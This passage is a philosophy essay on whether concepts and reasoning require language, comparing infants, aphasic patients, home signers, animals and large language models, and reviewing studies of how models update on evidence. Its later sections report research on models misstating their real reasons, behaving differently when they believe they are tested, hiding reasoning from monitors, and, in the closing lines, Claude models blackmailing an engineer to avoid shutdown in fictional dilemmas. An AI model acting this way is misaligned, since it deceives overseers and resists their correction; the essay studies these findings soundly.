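Human infants offer another test, since they have human brains but no sentences yet. In a 2018 study by Nicolò Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues, infants as young as 12 months saw a dinosaur and a flower go into different hiding places. They then saw that one place contained the dinosaur. If the other place turned out to contain a dinosaur too, they looked longer than if it contained the flower, as infants tend to do when surprised.

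This may show that the infants had worked out where the flower was. But Engelmann and colleagues point out that they may instead have guessed where each object was and corrected the guess when they saw the dinosaur, or simply kept track of the objects. The long age gap between this result and success with four cups also needs explaining. Either infants lack the inference until they are about three, or they have it earlier but cannot yet keep four cups in mind.

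Words seem to help children reason by elimination. In *Language facilitates 2.5-year-olds reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism*, Myrto Grigoroglou and colleagues told children which cup was empty instead of showing them, and children of two and a half then passed the task with four cups. Perhaps hearing "not" led them to set the thought out as a logician would, or perhaps they paid more attention to being told than to seeing an empty cup. Either way, the children already understood some sentences, so the result cannot show whether they could have learned to reason this way without understanding any.

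### Adults who have lost language

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage. In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man with aphasia so severe that he could not produce or understand sentences, though he still had some single words. He could reason about causes, and he passed tests of whether he could recognize someone else's false belief. In 2005 Varley and colleagues reported on three men who could not use word order to understand sentences like "the lion chased the man". They could still tell that taking 13 from 59 differs from taking 59 from 13.

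These cases are a problem for Bermúdez, who held that people think about thoughts using sentences. A man who cannot form sentences seems to have thought about what someone else believed. Bermúdez could reply that the man's remaining words were enough, or that his inner speech was better than his tests suggested. Both replies are hard to reconcile with how little the man understood.

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson bring such cases together with evidence from brain scans in a 2024 *Nature* article, "Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought". Certain brain areas respond strongly when people read or listen to sentences, but little when the same people do arithmetic, solve logical problems or think about other minds. Martin Monti and colleagues found in 2009 that even inferences that depend on "if", "or" and "not" rely mostly on areas outside the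 language areas. Fedorenko and her co-authors also point out that some people speak fluently but reason poorly, so having language does not guarantee thought.

The other half of their argument is that languages have the features we would expect of a good tool for communicating. Common words tend to be short, and words that depend on one another tend to be close together in a sentence, which makes sentences easier to produce and understand. This is some evidence that the need to communicate shaped languages, but a tool shaped for one purpose can also serve another. For example, people who write out a long calculation use symbols to think as well as to communicate.

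The evidence from patients is also more mixed than these cases suggest. Juliana Baldo and colleagues found in 2005 that stroke patients with worse language did worse at sorting cards by a rule they had to work out. Strokes rarely damage only one ability, so the two problems may have had a common cause. But people without brain damage also did worse on a similar test when they had to keep repeating a meaningless syllable, so inner speech may help with some reasoning even if people can reason without it.

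Still, some people reason well after losing almost all grammar, which is strong evidence that adult reasoning does not consist of silent sentences. This is not a serious problem for McDowell or Davidson, because neither claimed otherwise. They held that learning a language gives a person the ability to reason or think. Varley's patients had all learned a language and used it for decades, so they may have kept that ability after losing their grammar.

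### Growing up without a language

Deaf people whose families do not sign, and who meet no other signers, provide better evidence on whether reasoning has to be learned through language. Many invent gestures to use at home, so they are not entirely without language, but nobody has taught them a full one. Fedorenko and her co-authors stress that such people can think in complex ways, but accept that lacking a language harms their development.

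Some of the best evidence comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children who met at new schools from the late 1970s created a sign language. Children who came later learned a richer version. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested both groups' understanding of false beliefs, using a picture task that needed few signs. The younger signers did much better, although the older ones were adults with far more experience of other people. Two years later, the older signers had learned more signs for mental states and improved on the test.

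Davidson might welcome this result, since he thought that the idea of a false belief comes from communicating. But the older signers held jobs, had friends and talked to one another in signs before they passed the test. On his view, they would have had no beliefs then unless they already had the idea of a false belief. It is much more plausible that they had beliefs but lacked practice in thinking about them. Language may have helped them by letting them learn what other people thought.

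Number shows a similar pattern. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied Nicaraguan adults who had only home signs but earned and spent money. These adults could match small sets exactly, but their answers were often only roughly right for sets of more than three. Living among people who count does not appear to be enough to give someone the ability to match larger sets exactly, while learning to count does.

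Neither result shows that elimination has to be learned in this way. A woman with only home signs who fails to find her purse in one room and then looks in the other may be doing just what a speaker does. The four-cup task needs no words, so researchers could give it to adults like her. If they passed as easily as speakers do, it would be hard to argue that the disjunctive syllogism depends on learning the word "or". If they failed as the chimpanzees did, that would be better evidence that the inference requires language than any experiment on apes, because a difference between species could not explain the failure.

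## What each view implies for artificial systems

A deaf adult with only home signs has a human body and human needs but no full language. A large language model has the opposite combination, since it can discuss thirst and lions fluently but has never been thirsty or in danger. Davidson, Dreyfus and Haugeland argued about machines directly, and Gadamer remarked in passing that computers give the "right" answer faster than an examination candidate. For most other views, we have to work out what they imply about machines.

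### A world without an environment

Gadamer held that to have language is to have a world, and that an animal's needs bind it to its environment. Taken literally, this would mean that a language model has a world but no environment. Since it doesn't need food or have to avoid danger, it might even seem freer than any human being to present things as they are.

But Gadamer described this freedom as something a living creature gains by rising above the pressures on it. A thirsty woman who stops at the waterhole to ask whether the water is clean has stepped back from her thirst. A model that writes a sensible paragraph about clean water has no thirst to step back from, so the paragraph doesn't show this freedom, just as refusing a drink doesn't show self-control in someone who dislikes alcohol.

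This is a good reason to deny that the model has achieved detachment, but a weaker one to deny that it grasps things as they are, which is also part of what Gadamer meant by having a world. A creature that had never feared a lion or wanted anything from one might still know what a lion is.

McDowell offers a further reason for doubt, though he was discussing human knowledge. In *Mind and World* he warned that if experience gave us no reasons for our beliefs, our thinking would be a "frictionless spinning in a void". This description seems to fit a system that has dealt only with text.

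*Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games* makes the worry more precise using a distinction Sellars drew in 1954. Going from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" is a move within language. Saying "it is raining" because one sees rain is a language-entry transition, and picking up an umbrella because one has said "I'll take an umbrella" is a language-departure transition. A model that deals only in text makes only moves within language. The paper proposes that conversation with users can connect the model to the world. But when a user sees rain and types "it is raining here", the user makes the language-entry transition, and the model receives only another sentence. Unlike the model, a prisoner in a windowless cell who learns about the weather only from visitors has seen rain before.

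Many current systems take in images and sound as well as text. Such a system does better than a cat on one of McDowell's tests, because it can put what its camera picks up, such as rain, into words and draw conclusions from it. He would probably still deny that it sees the rain. For him, reason is the second nature of an animal that grows up among others and inherits from them both a body of reasons and a duty to criticise them. Engineers can give a model much of that body of reasons as training text, but it is less clear how they would give it the duty to criticise them.

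M. Beatrice Fazi argues in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* that models build "a representational world within" from their training and do not refer to *the* world. Shane Denson had already objected in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* that it makes little sense to credit AI with separate worlds, detached from the experience people share. Gadamer would have objected similarly, since he thought of the world as common ground between speakers. A closed inner world would be more like Uexküll's environment, a selection that the system cannot get beyond.

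### What the model's words are about

Davidson did not rule out thinking machines in principle. In "Turing's Test", an essay in *Problems of Rationality*, he imagined finding out that his best friend was made of silicon. He said he would still consider his friend a person and would change his mind about what a person can be made of.

Donald Davidson objected to the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Davidson thought typed answers could show that a machine puts words together correctly, but not that it means anything by them. To discover what it means, the interrogator would have to see which things in their shared surroundings cause its responses. The machine would also need a history of dealing with such things and with other speakers. Davidson also required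 such a history in his thought experiment about an exact copy of himself that lightning creates in a swamp. The copy says "house" just as he does, but he denied that it means anything by the word, because it never learned it.

When a child says "table", the table causes both her response and ours, whereas a text-only model that produces the word is responding to other words. On Davidson's view, the model and the people who interpret it therefore have sentences in common, but no objects that they both respond to.

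One could reply that the causes go back beyond the text to people who wrote about tables because they had seen some. The philosopher Steffen Koch argues that the names a model produces refer in this way, through chains of communication that lead back to the people its sources were writing about. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model belongs to such chains, but holds that its sentences can still be true or false because of what its designers intended. Similarly, a railway timetable can be wrong about the last train without having beliefs about trains. Both proposals explain how a model's sentences could be about tables, but neither shows that the model has thoughts about them.

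In *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny even that a language model's sentences have literal meaning. They argue that words have such meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. This seems too strong. If a chatbot says that the last train leaves at eleven and it leaves at ten, a passenger who misses it will reasonably complain that the answer was false, and an answer must mean something to be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the passenger supplied the meaning herself, but then they would have to say the same about a printed timetable, unless its printer's intentions are enough to give it meaning.

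*Davidson on Turing* (2005) points out a gap in Davidson's argument. Even if John cannot think about his friend Bob without some causal connection to Bob, it does not follow that every thought needs such a connection. No one has causal contact with prime numbers, so perhaps a text-only model could think about them even if it could not think about Bob. Davidson would answer that no creature can think about anything until it has the idea of objective truth, and that this idea comes from sharing objects with others, but he admitted that he did not know how to prove this step.

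Davidson also required a thinker to be able to interpret what other people say, which language models do well. One of his favourite examples was Sheridan's Mrs Malaprop, who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means an arrangement of epithets. A model can usually explain slips like this. Koťátko (2025), in *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči*, compares Davidson's theory with systems that can handle linguistic tricks and shifts from one kind of discourse to another. If such a system also had a camera and a long history of talking with people about what they could both see, it would be hard to exclude on Davidson's grounds.

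### Whether a model can commit itself

Brandom's parrot says "that's red" when it sees something red but knows nothing about what follows from that. A text-only model has never seen anything red, but it can infer from "the berry is red" that the berry is coloured, is not green and may be ripe. So it seems to have the inferential ability that Brandom said the parrot lacks.

In "Sapience without sentience: an inferentialist approach to LLMs" (2026), Ryan Simonelli argues that a mind could have concepts without an animal's awareness. Inferentialists hold that having a concept is mastering its role in inferences. If they are right, and if a system can learn that role from enough text, then a system with no sensations could have the concept of red, or even of thirst. Brandom's theory leaves room for this. It requires somebody to apply colour words by looking, but not everyone who has colour concepts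 must do so, and a woman blind from birth can know what follows from something's being red.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, recommend Brandom's account of meaning for language models. They reject accounts that explain a sentence's meaning by the conditions under which it is true, because they think these accounts imply, counterintuitively, that a model's sentences have no meaning. Brandom explains meaning by the norms speakers follow, without starting from what is in their minds. Arai and Tsugawa conclude that we can apply his account and stay neutral about whether models have intentions.

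This neutrality limits what they can establish. If people give words their inferential roles, a model's words may have those roles because the words are ours. It remains open whether the model itself has the concepts or only produces sentences that we can score.

"LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" makes the opposing case. Sambrotta (2026) endorses and extends it in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*. As Sambrotta presents it, the article relies on Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely acting in accordance with one. A model's answers may fit the norms of inference, but training has taught it only which words tend to follow which. Brandom's term for treating such a regularity as a rule is "regularism".

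But a regularity in the mechanism does not prevent someone from following a rule, since a child's brain presumably picks up statistical patterns too. Sambrotta (2023) argues in *If God Looked Into AIs* that following a rule is not a matter of what goes on inside. If so, whether a model follows a rule depends on whether others can treat it as right or wrong and whether it can take part in this practice itself, not on the statistics inside it.

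People do treat a model's answers as better or worse during training. Arai and Tsugawa describe the usual method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and engineers train a second system, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. For each pair, they try to reduce

loss = −ln σ(score of preferred answer − score of other answer)

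where σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points, σ is about 0.88 and the loss falls to about 0.13. The engineers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from how it behaved before.

Arai and Tsugawa take training on people's rankings of answers as a source of norms for the model. Sambrotta counts it as statistical calibration, because nobody takes the model to have made a commitment that it must defend or withdraw. A ranking is certainly less informative than ordinary criticism. When Ben tells Ana, "But you said it was red," she learns which of her claims conflict. A person who ranks one answer below another may dislike a false premise in it or only its tone, and the score does not distinguish these. But engineers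 also train models on problems whose answers they can check, such as mathematics problems. The reward then depends on getting the answer right, so it is misleading to say that training teaches a model only which words usually go together.

Eppler and Heil argue in *Towards a Pragmatical Grounding of Large Language Models* that models do not keep score in Brandom's sense. Scorekeeping happens during a conversation, but a model's parameters, the numbers that engineers set in training, do not change while it talks. They consider the objection that a model has the whole conversation available as it produces each word, and reply that a new commitment should affect everything connected with it. They quote Brandom's remark from 2008 that updating is "highly sensitive to collateral commitments or beliefs".

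A model with fixed parameters can still use new information in different tasks. Suppose Ben tells a model that the red berries on his bush are poisonous, and later asks it for a jam recipe and for something his children could pick. What he said about the berries can affect both answers, though it will not affect the model's next conversation with someone else unless its developers have given it a separate memory. But we can still hold a man with amnesia to what he says during a conversation, even though he may forget it within minutes.

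When a model gives false information, it is harder to say who is committed to the claim. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable. This looks like what philosophers call proxy assertion, in which one party speaks on behalf of another. In a commentary, Sambrotta rejects that as a general account, because in a typical exchange there is no clear party for whom the chatbot speaks. Sambrotta also rejects the idea that models are like small children, who have begun to make assertions but are not yet fully responsible for them. Sambrotta instead proposes that users play a game of make-believe in which the text counts as somebody's claim, and calls the model's outputs "degenerate speech acts".

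Parents hold a two-year-old to what she says before she can fully answer for it, and this is partly how she learns to. If treating a child as if she could already answer for her words can help make her a speaker, we need to know why the same treatment could not work for a machine. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) points to reciprocity, since Brandom's scorekeepers assess one another, while a model only contributes to the circulation of messages. Yet a model can point out that a user has contradicted herself, and she may withdraw a claim as a result. The philosopher Pete Wolfendale's phrase, quoted in the title of Belshaw's *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*, describes this position well.

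In the 2023 paper, Sambrotta gave a more specific reason why models cannot be players. To hold someone responsible, we must be able to reward or punish her, and a machine that cannot suffer or enjoy anything cannot take what we do as reward or punishment. If this is right, Simonelli is wrong, because sapience would require at least some sentience. But on Brandom's account, a penalty may simply be a loss of standing. A user who stops believing a chatbot after a false answer takes away the chatbot's entitlement without hurting it. Sambrotta could still reply that the chatbot has no reason to mind losing that entitlement.

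### Bodies and caring

Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, when programmers were trying to build intelligence out of explicit facts and rules. He argued that a program with a large store of facts would need a rule for picking out the relevant ones, then another rule for when to apply the first, and so on. On his account, people avoid this regress because their needs and bodily skills have already organised the situation for them. A thirsty woman sees something to drink from without first searching through what she knows about cups and puddles.

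Language models do not depend on rules of that kind, but Dreyfus also considered learning networks. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart argued that a network will generalise from its own experience as we do only if it shares our needs, desires and emotions, and has a body like ours. Otherwise it may pick up some pattern that nobody cares about. In the 1992 edition, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus told the story of a network that the army had supposedly trained to find tanks hidden in forests. All the photographs with tanks came from a sunny day and the others from a cloudy one, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. (The story may be a legend, but the problem is real.)

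The Dreyfus brothers allowed that a trainer could teach a network the associations that people make. Nobody taught language models each association, but the models learned from text by people with bodies, who mostly wrote about what mattered to them. A model can learn from this text which facts about cups are relevant to a thirsty person without ever being thirsty. If Hubert Dreyfus's argument was that no machine could talk sensibly about everyday life without a body, language models show that it was wrong. He could still maintain that a model's sense of what matters comes from ours.

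The American philosopher John Haugeland also made two arguments, one of which has held up much better than the other. In "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), he discussed the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." To know that "it" means the raincoat, a reader has to know a good deal about raincoats and bathtubs. Such sentences were a serious obstacle for programs then, but language models now handle them easily.

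Haugeland also argued that understanding a story about guilt or folly takes someone who cares what sort of person she is. He said the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". Lemelin returns to this early work to ask whether language models understand what they say and the world it represents.

Haugeland's later account of objects, which Temple uses, explains why caring might matter even for a log in a river. Someone who takes the log to be a real thing insists on finding out whether it is wood or a crocodile. Engineers can train a model to notice and remove contradictions, which may look like insisting from the outside. Haugeland would say, plausibly, that the model has nothing at stake in getting it right. But a mathematician who spends years on a proof cares about something her body does not need, so Haugeland's requirement is more about having something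 to lose than about having a body. He would not have been satisfied by an antelope either, because although it cares a great deal about water, there is little sign that it cares whether its beliefs are consistent.

### Goals without a good

MacIntyre tied an animal's reasons to its good, or what helps it flourish. A language model booking a flight for a user might find the airline's website down, try a travel agency, and stop once it has a ticket. It would have done something else if it had calculated that the agency could not sell one. So it meets the part of MacIntyre's test that a dolphin meets by giving up a detour when the fish are no longer there. But the ticket is good for the user, and nothing in the model's life, if it has one, goes better because of it. A plant is the opposite case, since water is good for it but it does not set out to find any.

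MacIntyre's view therefore seems to imply that the model has no reason of its own to book the flight. One could object that people often act for the good of others. A travel agent who books the same flight may not care about the trip. But she wants to keep her job or to be helpful, and MacIntyre could explain her reason by how these matter in a good human life. He could not explain the model's booking this way without first showing that the model can flourish.

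Hurley's account is more favourable to machines, because she asked how an animal pursues its goals, not whether reaching them is good for it. A model that makes bookings online can use different means to the same end, and could use the same website for a different end. Hurley explained mistakes by appealing to complex control and to the functions that evolution gives an animal's abilities. The model did not evolve, but engineers kept some of its dispositions and weakened others, depending on what those dispositions led the model to do. If training can give abilities functions as natural selection does, the model makes a mistake when it books the wrong day, rather than merely succeeding at booking a different one.

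Hurley did not propose this, and it faces a difficulty because training rewards what the evaluators score highly, which may not be what they wanted. If they gave high scores to answers that sounded confident, a confident false answer could count as a failure to inform or a success at sounding confident. Similar doubts arise about animals, since a frog that snaps at a pellet may be failing to catch a fly or succeeding in catching a small dark thing. Hurley would look at what the system does next. A model that finds the wrong date on the ticket and changes it has treated the date as part of what it was trying to get right.

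### Denying concepts to both, or granting them to both

These requirements rank an antelope and a text-only language model very differently:

| | Antelope | Text-only language model |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent sentences | No | Yes |
| Others can challenge what it says | No | Yes, though who must answer is disputed |
| Contact with lions and water | Yes | Only through what people have written |
| Bodily skill | Yes | No |
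| Needs of its own | Yes | No |

If language is enough for having concepts, a language model has them. If language is also necessary, an antelope does not. If concepts instead grow out of bodily coping and need, the antelope has a better claim to them than the model. A philosopher who adopted the language requirement to mark what is special about human beings may be uncomfortable that a machine now meets it more easily than any nonhuman animal. But the requirement only makes language necessary for concepts, so one can accept it and still hold that having concepts takes something more.

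Davidson required more than speech, so he could consistently deny thought to both the antelope and the machine. The antelope cannot speak, and a machine known only through typed messages shares no objects with its interpreters. His triangle explains why thought requires both speech and shared objects. Gadamer's view can also explain a double requirement, in his case language and needs. If language frees a creature from its needs, a creature without needs has nothing to be freed from. Without some such explanation, a double requirement looks as if it was chosen to fit only humans and justified afterwards. Even with an explanation, a double requirement does not exclude every machine. A robot that had to keep itself running and had long talked with people about things around them might satisfy Davidson, and Gadamer's followers would have to decide whether its need for power is anything like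 thirst.

One can also consistently grant concepts to both animals and language models, most easily by setting a modest standard. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, which appeal to the information a state carries, its causes, its structure or its function. None of these theories requires language, so an antelope could meet their conditions too. The difficulty is excluding the thermostat, which also carries information about the temperature and has a function. Carruthers answered this for bees by arguing that they use one piece of information for several purposes, and the same test would apply to models.

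Cappelen and Dever (2025) grant far more in *Going Whole Hog*, arguing that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They base this on ordinary observations of what it does and on assumptions about how mental abilities depend on one another. Davidson used a similar holism to deny that dogs have beliefs. He held that having one belief requires having many others, and he saw no sign of the others in dogs. Anyone who wants to attribute as much to the antelope as Cappelen and Dever do to ChatGPT has to explain how it could have the whole network of beliefs and abilities without speech, or accept that some minds have only part of it.

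Cappelen and Dever also criticise sceptics who dismiss a language model as "just" some kind of mechanism. People who credit animals with beliefs sometimes do this when they say that a model is only predicting words. A physiologist could trace an antelope's flight from ear to hoof without showing that the antelope had no view of its situation, and describing a model's mechanism doesn't show that the model has none either. One can consistently treat the two differently, but the reason has to be something the model lacks, such as needs or contact with things.

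Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, thinks that whether models speak depends on which theory of meaning one adopts rather than on disputed facts. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, also trace the disputes to deep disagreements about language and cognition. This is true of much of the table, since nobody doubts that the antelope drinks and the model does not. But some relevant facts are still in dispute. On Brandom's view, it matters whether a model that withdraws a claim also gives up what followed from it. On Melis and Monsó's view, it matters whether the model discounts a source that has proved unreliable.

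## Evidence on whether AI systems respond to reasons

A chimpanzee that sees a stone come out of the rattling box and turns to the other one cannot be copying what people do in such cases, because it has never read about any. A language model has been trained on many detective stories, court reports and science textbooks that describe lying witnesses or faulty instruments, and these usually go on to say what sensible people concluded. So if someone describes the boxes to a model and it picks the right one, it may have weighed the evidence, or it may have continued the story the way such stories usually continue.

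The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch made this argument about sentience in a 2023 essay, "What Has Feelings?". An animal that tends a wound, or gives up food to avoid a shock, gives some evidence that it feels pain. But human writing describes these signs and many others, and engineers train language models to write as people do, so a model may produce the signs whether or not it feels anything. Birch calls this the gaming problem.

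The argument applies only partly to reasons. Someone can write "it hurts" convincingly without being in pain, but imitating a person who reliably multiplies large numbers correctly requires getting the products right. Similarly, a model could not keep drawing the right conclusions from evidence that nobody has written about unless something in it tracked what the evidence supports. The argument is therefore a strong objection to tests of how well a model talks about reasons, but a much weaker objection to tests of what it concludes in new cases.

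Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to separate remembering an answer from working it out. Its researchers gave models the source code of programs with 21 known logic bugs, places where a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, 2026). Often nobody has written the rule down, so the model has to infer it from the program's apparent purpose. To score, a model had to supply an input that made the faulty program and the repaired one behave differently; a fluent explanation was not enough.

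The researchers also asked each model about the bugs without showing it the code. The newest models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, so finding those again proves little. But there were nine bugs among the 21 that no model recalled, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found five of them. A model might still have absorbed something about a bug that it could not recall when asked. However, the tests also found 127 bugs that the programs' maintainers apparently did not know about, and it is hard to see how any training text could have described those. This is good evidence that the model can reason from premises to a conclusion that nobody has drawn for it.

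### Giving up a conclusion

Finding a bug does not require a model to change its mind. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tests this with short reports of experiments. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain drug makes a gene more active. A report that a related drug made the gene more active supports it, and a report that the related drug made the gene less active counts against it. The paper measures how far each report moves a model's belief in decibans:

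weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(new odds ÷ old odds)

A rattle that tripled the odds on a box would weigh about 4.8 decibans, and evidence against the box would have a negative weight.

On average, every model updated in the right direction, and most gave little weight to inconclusive results. But they differed widely in how much they updated on the same evidence. Qwen3, when it answered without thinking first, updated the most and overreacted, while a version with further reinforcement learning was more selective. Judging how much a report should count is harder than getting the direction right, since a model could get the direction right just by checking whether the report and the hypothesis both contain the phrase "more active".

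Models seem to give up a conclusion less readily than they become more confident of one. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), every model became more confident when it received helpful evidence. Only GPT-4o responded to conflicting evidence as the paper's Bayesian standard predicts, and only when it stated its confidence in words. These models are now old, but in *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) found a similar imbalance among nine open and proprietary models. They generated conversations in which each turn adds new information and a formal check determines which conclusions follow. For example, someone who learns that Pip is a bird may conclude that Pip flies, but should withdraw this on learning that Pip is a penguin. Nearly all the models accepted evidence that agreed with their current view and resisted evidence against it.

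Several models correctly said that an update weakened their conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway. Perhaps they recognised the reason but did not respond to it, like the antelope that recognises that a rustle favours running but runs from blind panic. Or perhaps they produced "this weakens the conclusion" only because such words usually come next in this kind of text. To distinguish these explanations, one would have to check what else changed. A model that kept its answer but became more willing to bet against it would have taken some account of the evidence.

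*Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) added false statements to questions that the models could otherwise answer correctly. Even when instructed to correct any misinformation, the models corrected it only 48.25% of the time and still followed it 31% of the time. One very small model did worse with the instruction than without it. So a model may have the knowledge to refute a claim and fail to use it.

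*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) helps to explain such failures. It found that models often failed to retract mistakes they could recognise when asked separately. It used a probe, a simple program that learns to read a model's internal activity, to estimate whether the model was treating its own answer as true. Models retracted an answer when the probe indicated that they were treating it as false. Changing the internal activity directly also changed how often they retracted. This is better evidence than the wording of a retraction, because it connects the retraction to a state that helped to produce it.

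The surrounding text can also weaken a reason's influence on a model. In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether an AI's answer broke a rule. One answer told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, but found no violation when the same rule appeared within a long set. The models were nearly always more lenient with the longer set, and they became less consistent as the set grew.

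Another rule can legitimately change how much a reason counts, but nothing suggests that one did here. A tired official with a thick rulebook might make the same mistake, and we would say she had overlooked the rule, not that she was unable to apply it. Liao and colleagues found that prompting a model to reason in a structured way did not reliably help, but further training and clearer rules did.

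All this is evidence against a conclusion, whereas the stone in the box was closer to an undermining defeater. Experimenters could create a close parallel to the stone by telling a model about an invented gauge, letting it conclude from the reading that a tank is nearly empty, and then revealing that the gauge always gives that reading. The model should then return to its estimate from before the reading. Concluding that the tank must be full would be the mistake that Hofmann imagined in the child with the thermometer. In some trials, *From Evidence to Belief* attributed evidence to an anonymous online post from the start, which is a different test because the model has no conclusion to give up. Experimenters should score the model's estimate, not its explanation, and vary the fault so that the model cannot rely on a familiar story about broken gauges.

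### Owning a retraction

Brandom would want someone who withdraws a claim not only to change her estimate but also to stop relying on the claim and answer for what she said before. Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* applies this standard to a conversation with Claude Sonnet in November 2025.

Muhammad asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude answered that adults should generally be free to choose their relationships, and that AI companions can provide "genuine comfort" but also carry risks such as dependency. It concluded that governments should regulate them but not ban them. Muhammad then used harsher terms, including "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy", and asked Claude to reconsider. Claude agreed that these were serious concerns but kept its conclusion, pointing out that we regulate social media and dating apps for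 similar reasons. Muhammad objects that if companies are manipulating lonely people, free choice no longer supports the conclusion as strongly, and that Claude did not revise this part of its argument.

Finally, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies show AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude agreed that this conflicted with what it had said and that bans would become easier to defend. But it kept using phrases like "if the data showed" and never said that its earlier claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described what revising its view would involve but did not revise it.

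This last result is less damaging than it looks. Alcohol may comfort a drinker even if it makes her lonelier over the years, so the studies would weaken the claim about comfort as a reason against a ban, but would not show that it was false. Claude's only grounds for believing in the studies were also Muhammad's stipulation, and a careful person might have answered conditionally too. The harsher vocabulary is a better test, because Claude accepted that manipulation was a serious risk and still gave free choice the same role.

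Muhammad considers the objection that many people would do no better, and replies that people's lapses occur within a practice in which others can later hold them to what they said. Claude has no stable score of its own to be held to. But within a conversation, we can at least test whether withdrawing a claim affects Claude's other answers. After Claude conceded the point about manipulation, Muhammad could have asked it to advise a lonely friend who was thinking of paying for an AI companion. If Claude warned her about manipulation without being prompted, the concession would have changed more than one answer.

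AI agents that keep notes between tasks face the same problem over longer periods. An agent may record that something is fit to publish and rely on that verdict after the reasons for it no longer hold. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) tests having the agent record its reasons for each verdict and consult them later. In the main setting, this was nearly as safe as checking everything again and took 37% fewer checks. It worked only to the extent that the agent had recorded its reasons. The notes served some of the same purpose as Ben's memory of what Ana's claim about the berry depended on.

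### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An AI agent, like a person, can misstate its reasons. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions and justified their choices without mentioning the pattern. Tamera Lanham and colleagues found that removing some of a model's written reasoning could leave its answer unchanged.

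*Keep Your Receipts* (2026) proposes a direct check on a model that extracts facts from a collection of documents and links them together. For each result, the model lists which sets of documents would be enough to support it. These lists imply which results could no longer be reached if some of the documents were missing. One can test this by deleting those documents and having the same model rebuild the result from the rest. If the model still reaches a result that its list implied it could not, it misreported what the result depended on.

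The paper also explains why it is not enough to ask a second model whether the documents support the result. The second model can judge whether the documents are a good reason for the result (a normative reason), but not whether they were the first model's reason for it (a motivating reason). The method tests a model's motivating reasons in a way we cannot easily test a person's, since nobody can make a woman forget one newspaper article and form her opinion again.

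Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete guide to how models reach their answers. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. A model that writes less is not necessarily reasoning less, so researchers have to look inside the model to study its reasoning.

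Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description alone. They rewarded both copies for accurate reconstruction, so a description has to carry information about the state. But the training does not directly reward true descriptions, so a description could still mislead someone who reads it as ordinary English. The researchers therefore checked important findings by other methods. In Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases in which the model took itself to be in a test but did not say so.

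A model that recognises a reasoning test may answer as it thinks the experimenter wants, which matters for every experiment of this kind. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a surprising case in which models that often think about how they are being tested respected warnings *more* often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the models' beliefs about a test's purpose partly explain the difference. Chimpanzees can also respond to an experimenter's cues, but they are unlikely to have beliefs about what results she hopes to get.

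A model's reports about itself are the easiest evidence to dismiss as imitation, since people have written so much about their own minds. Lindsey addressed this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), published by Anthropic. He inserted the internal pattern for a particular concept into a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best models detected and named the concept in about a fifth of trials, and almost never reported one when he had inserted nothing. They could not have learned from human text which concept he had chosen. However, the ability is unreliable, and detecting a thought does not show that a model knows why it has that thought.

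### Learning from reasons

A model that can learn from the reason for a decision, and not only from the decision, should do better in unfamiliar situations where the same reason applies. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. Earlier Claude models had sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

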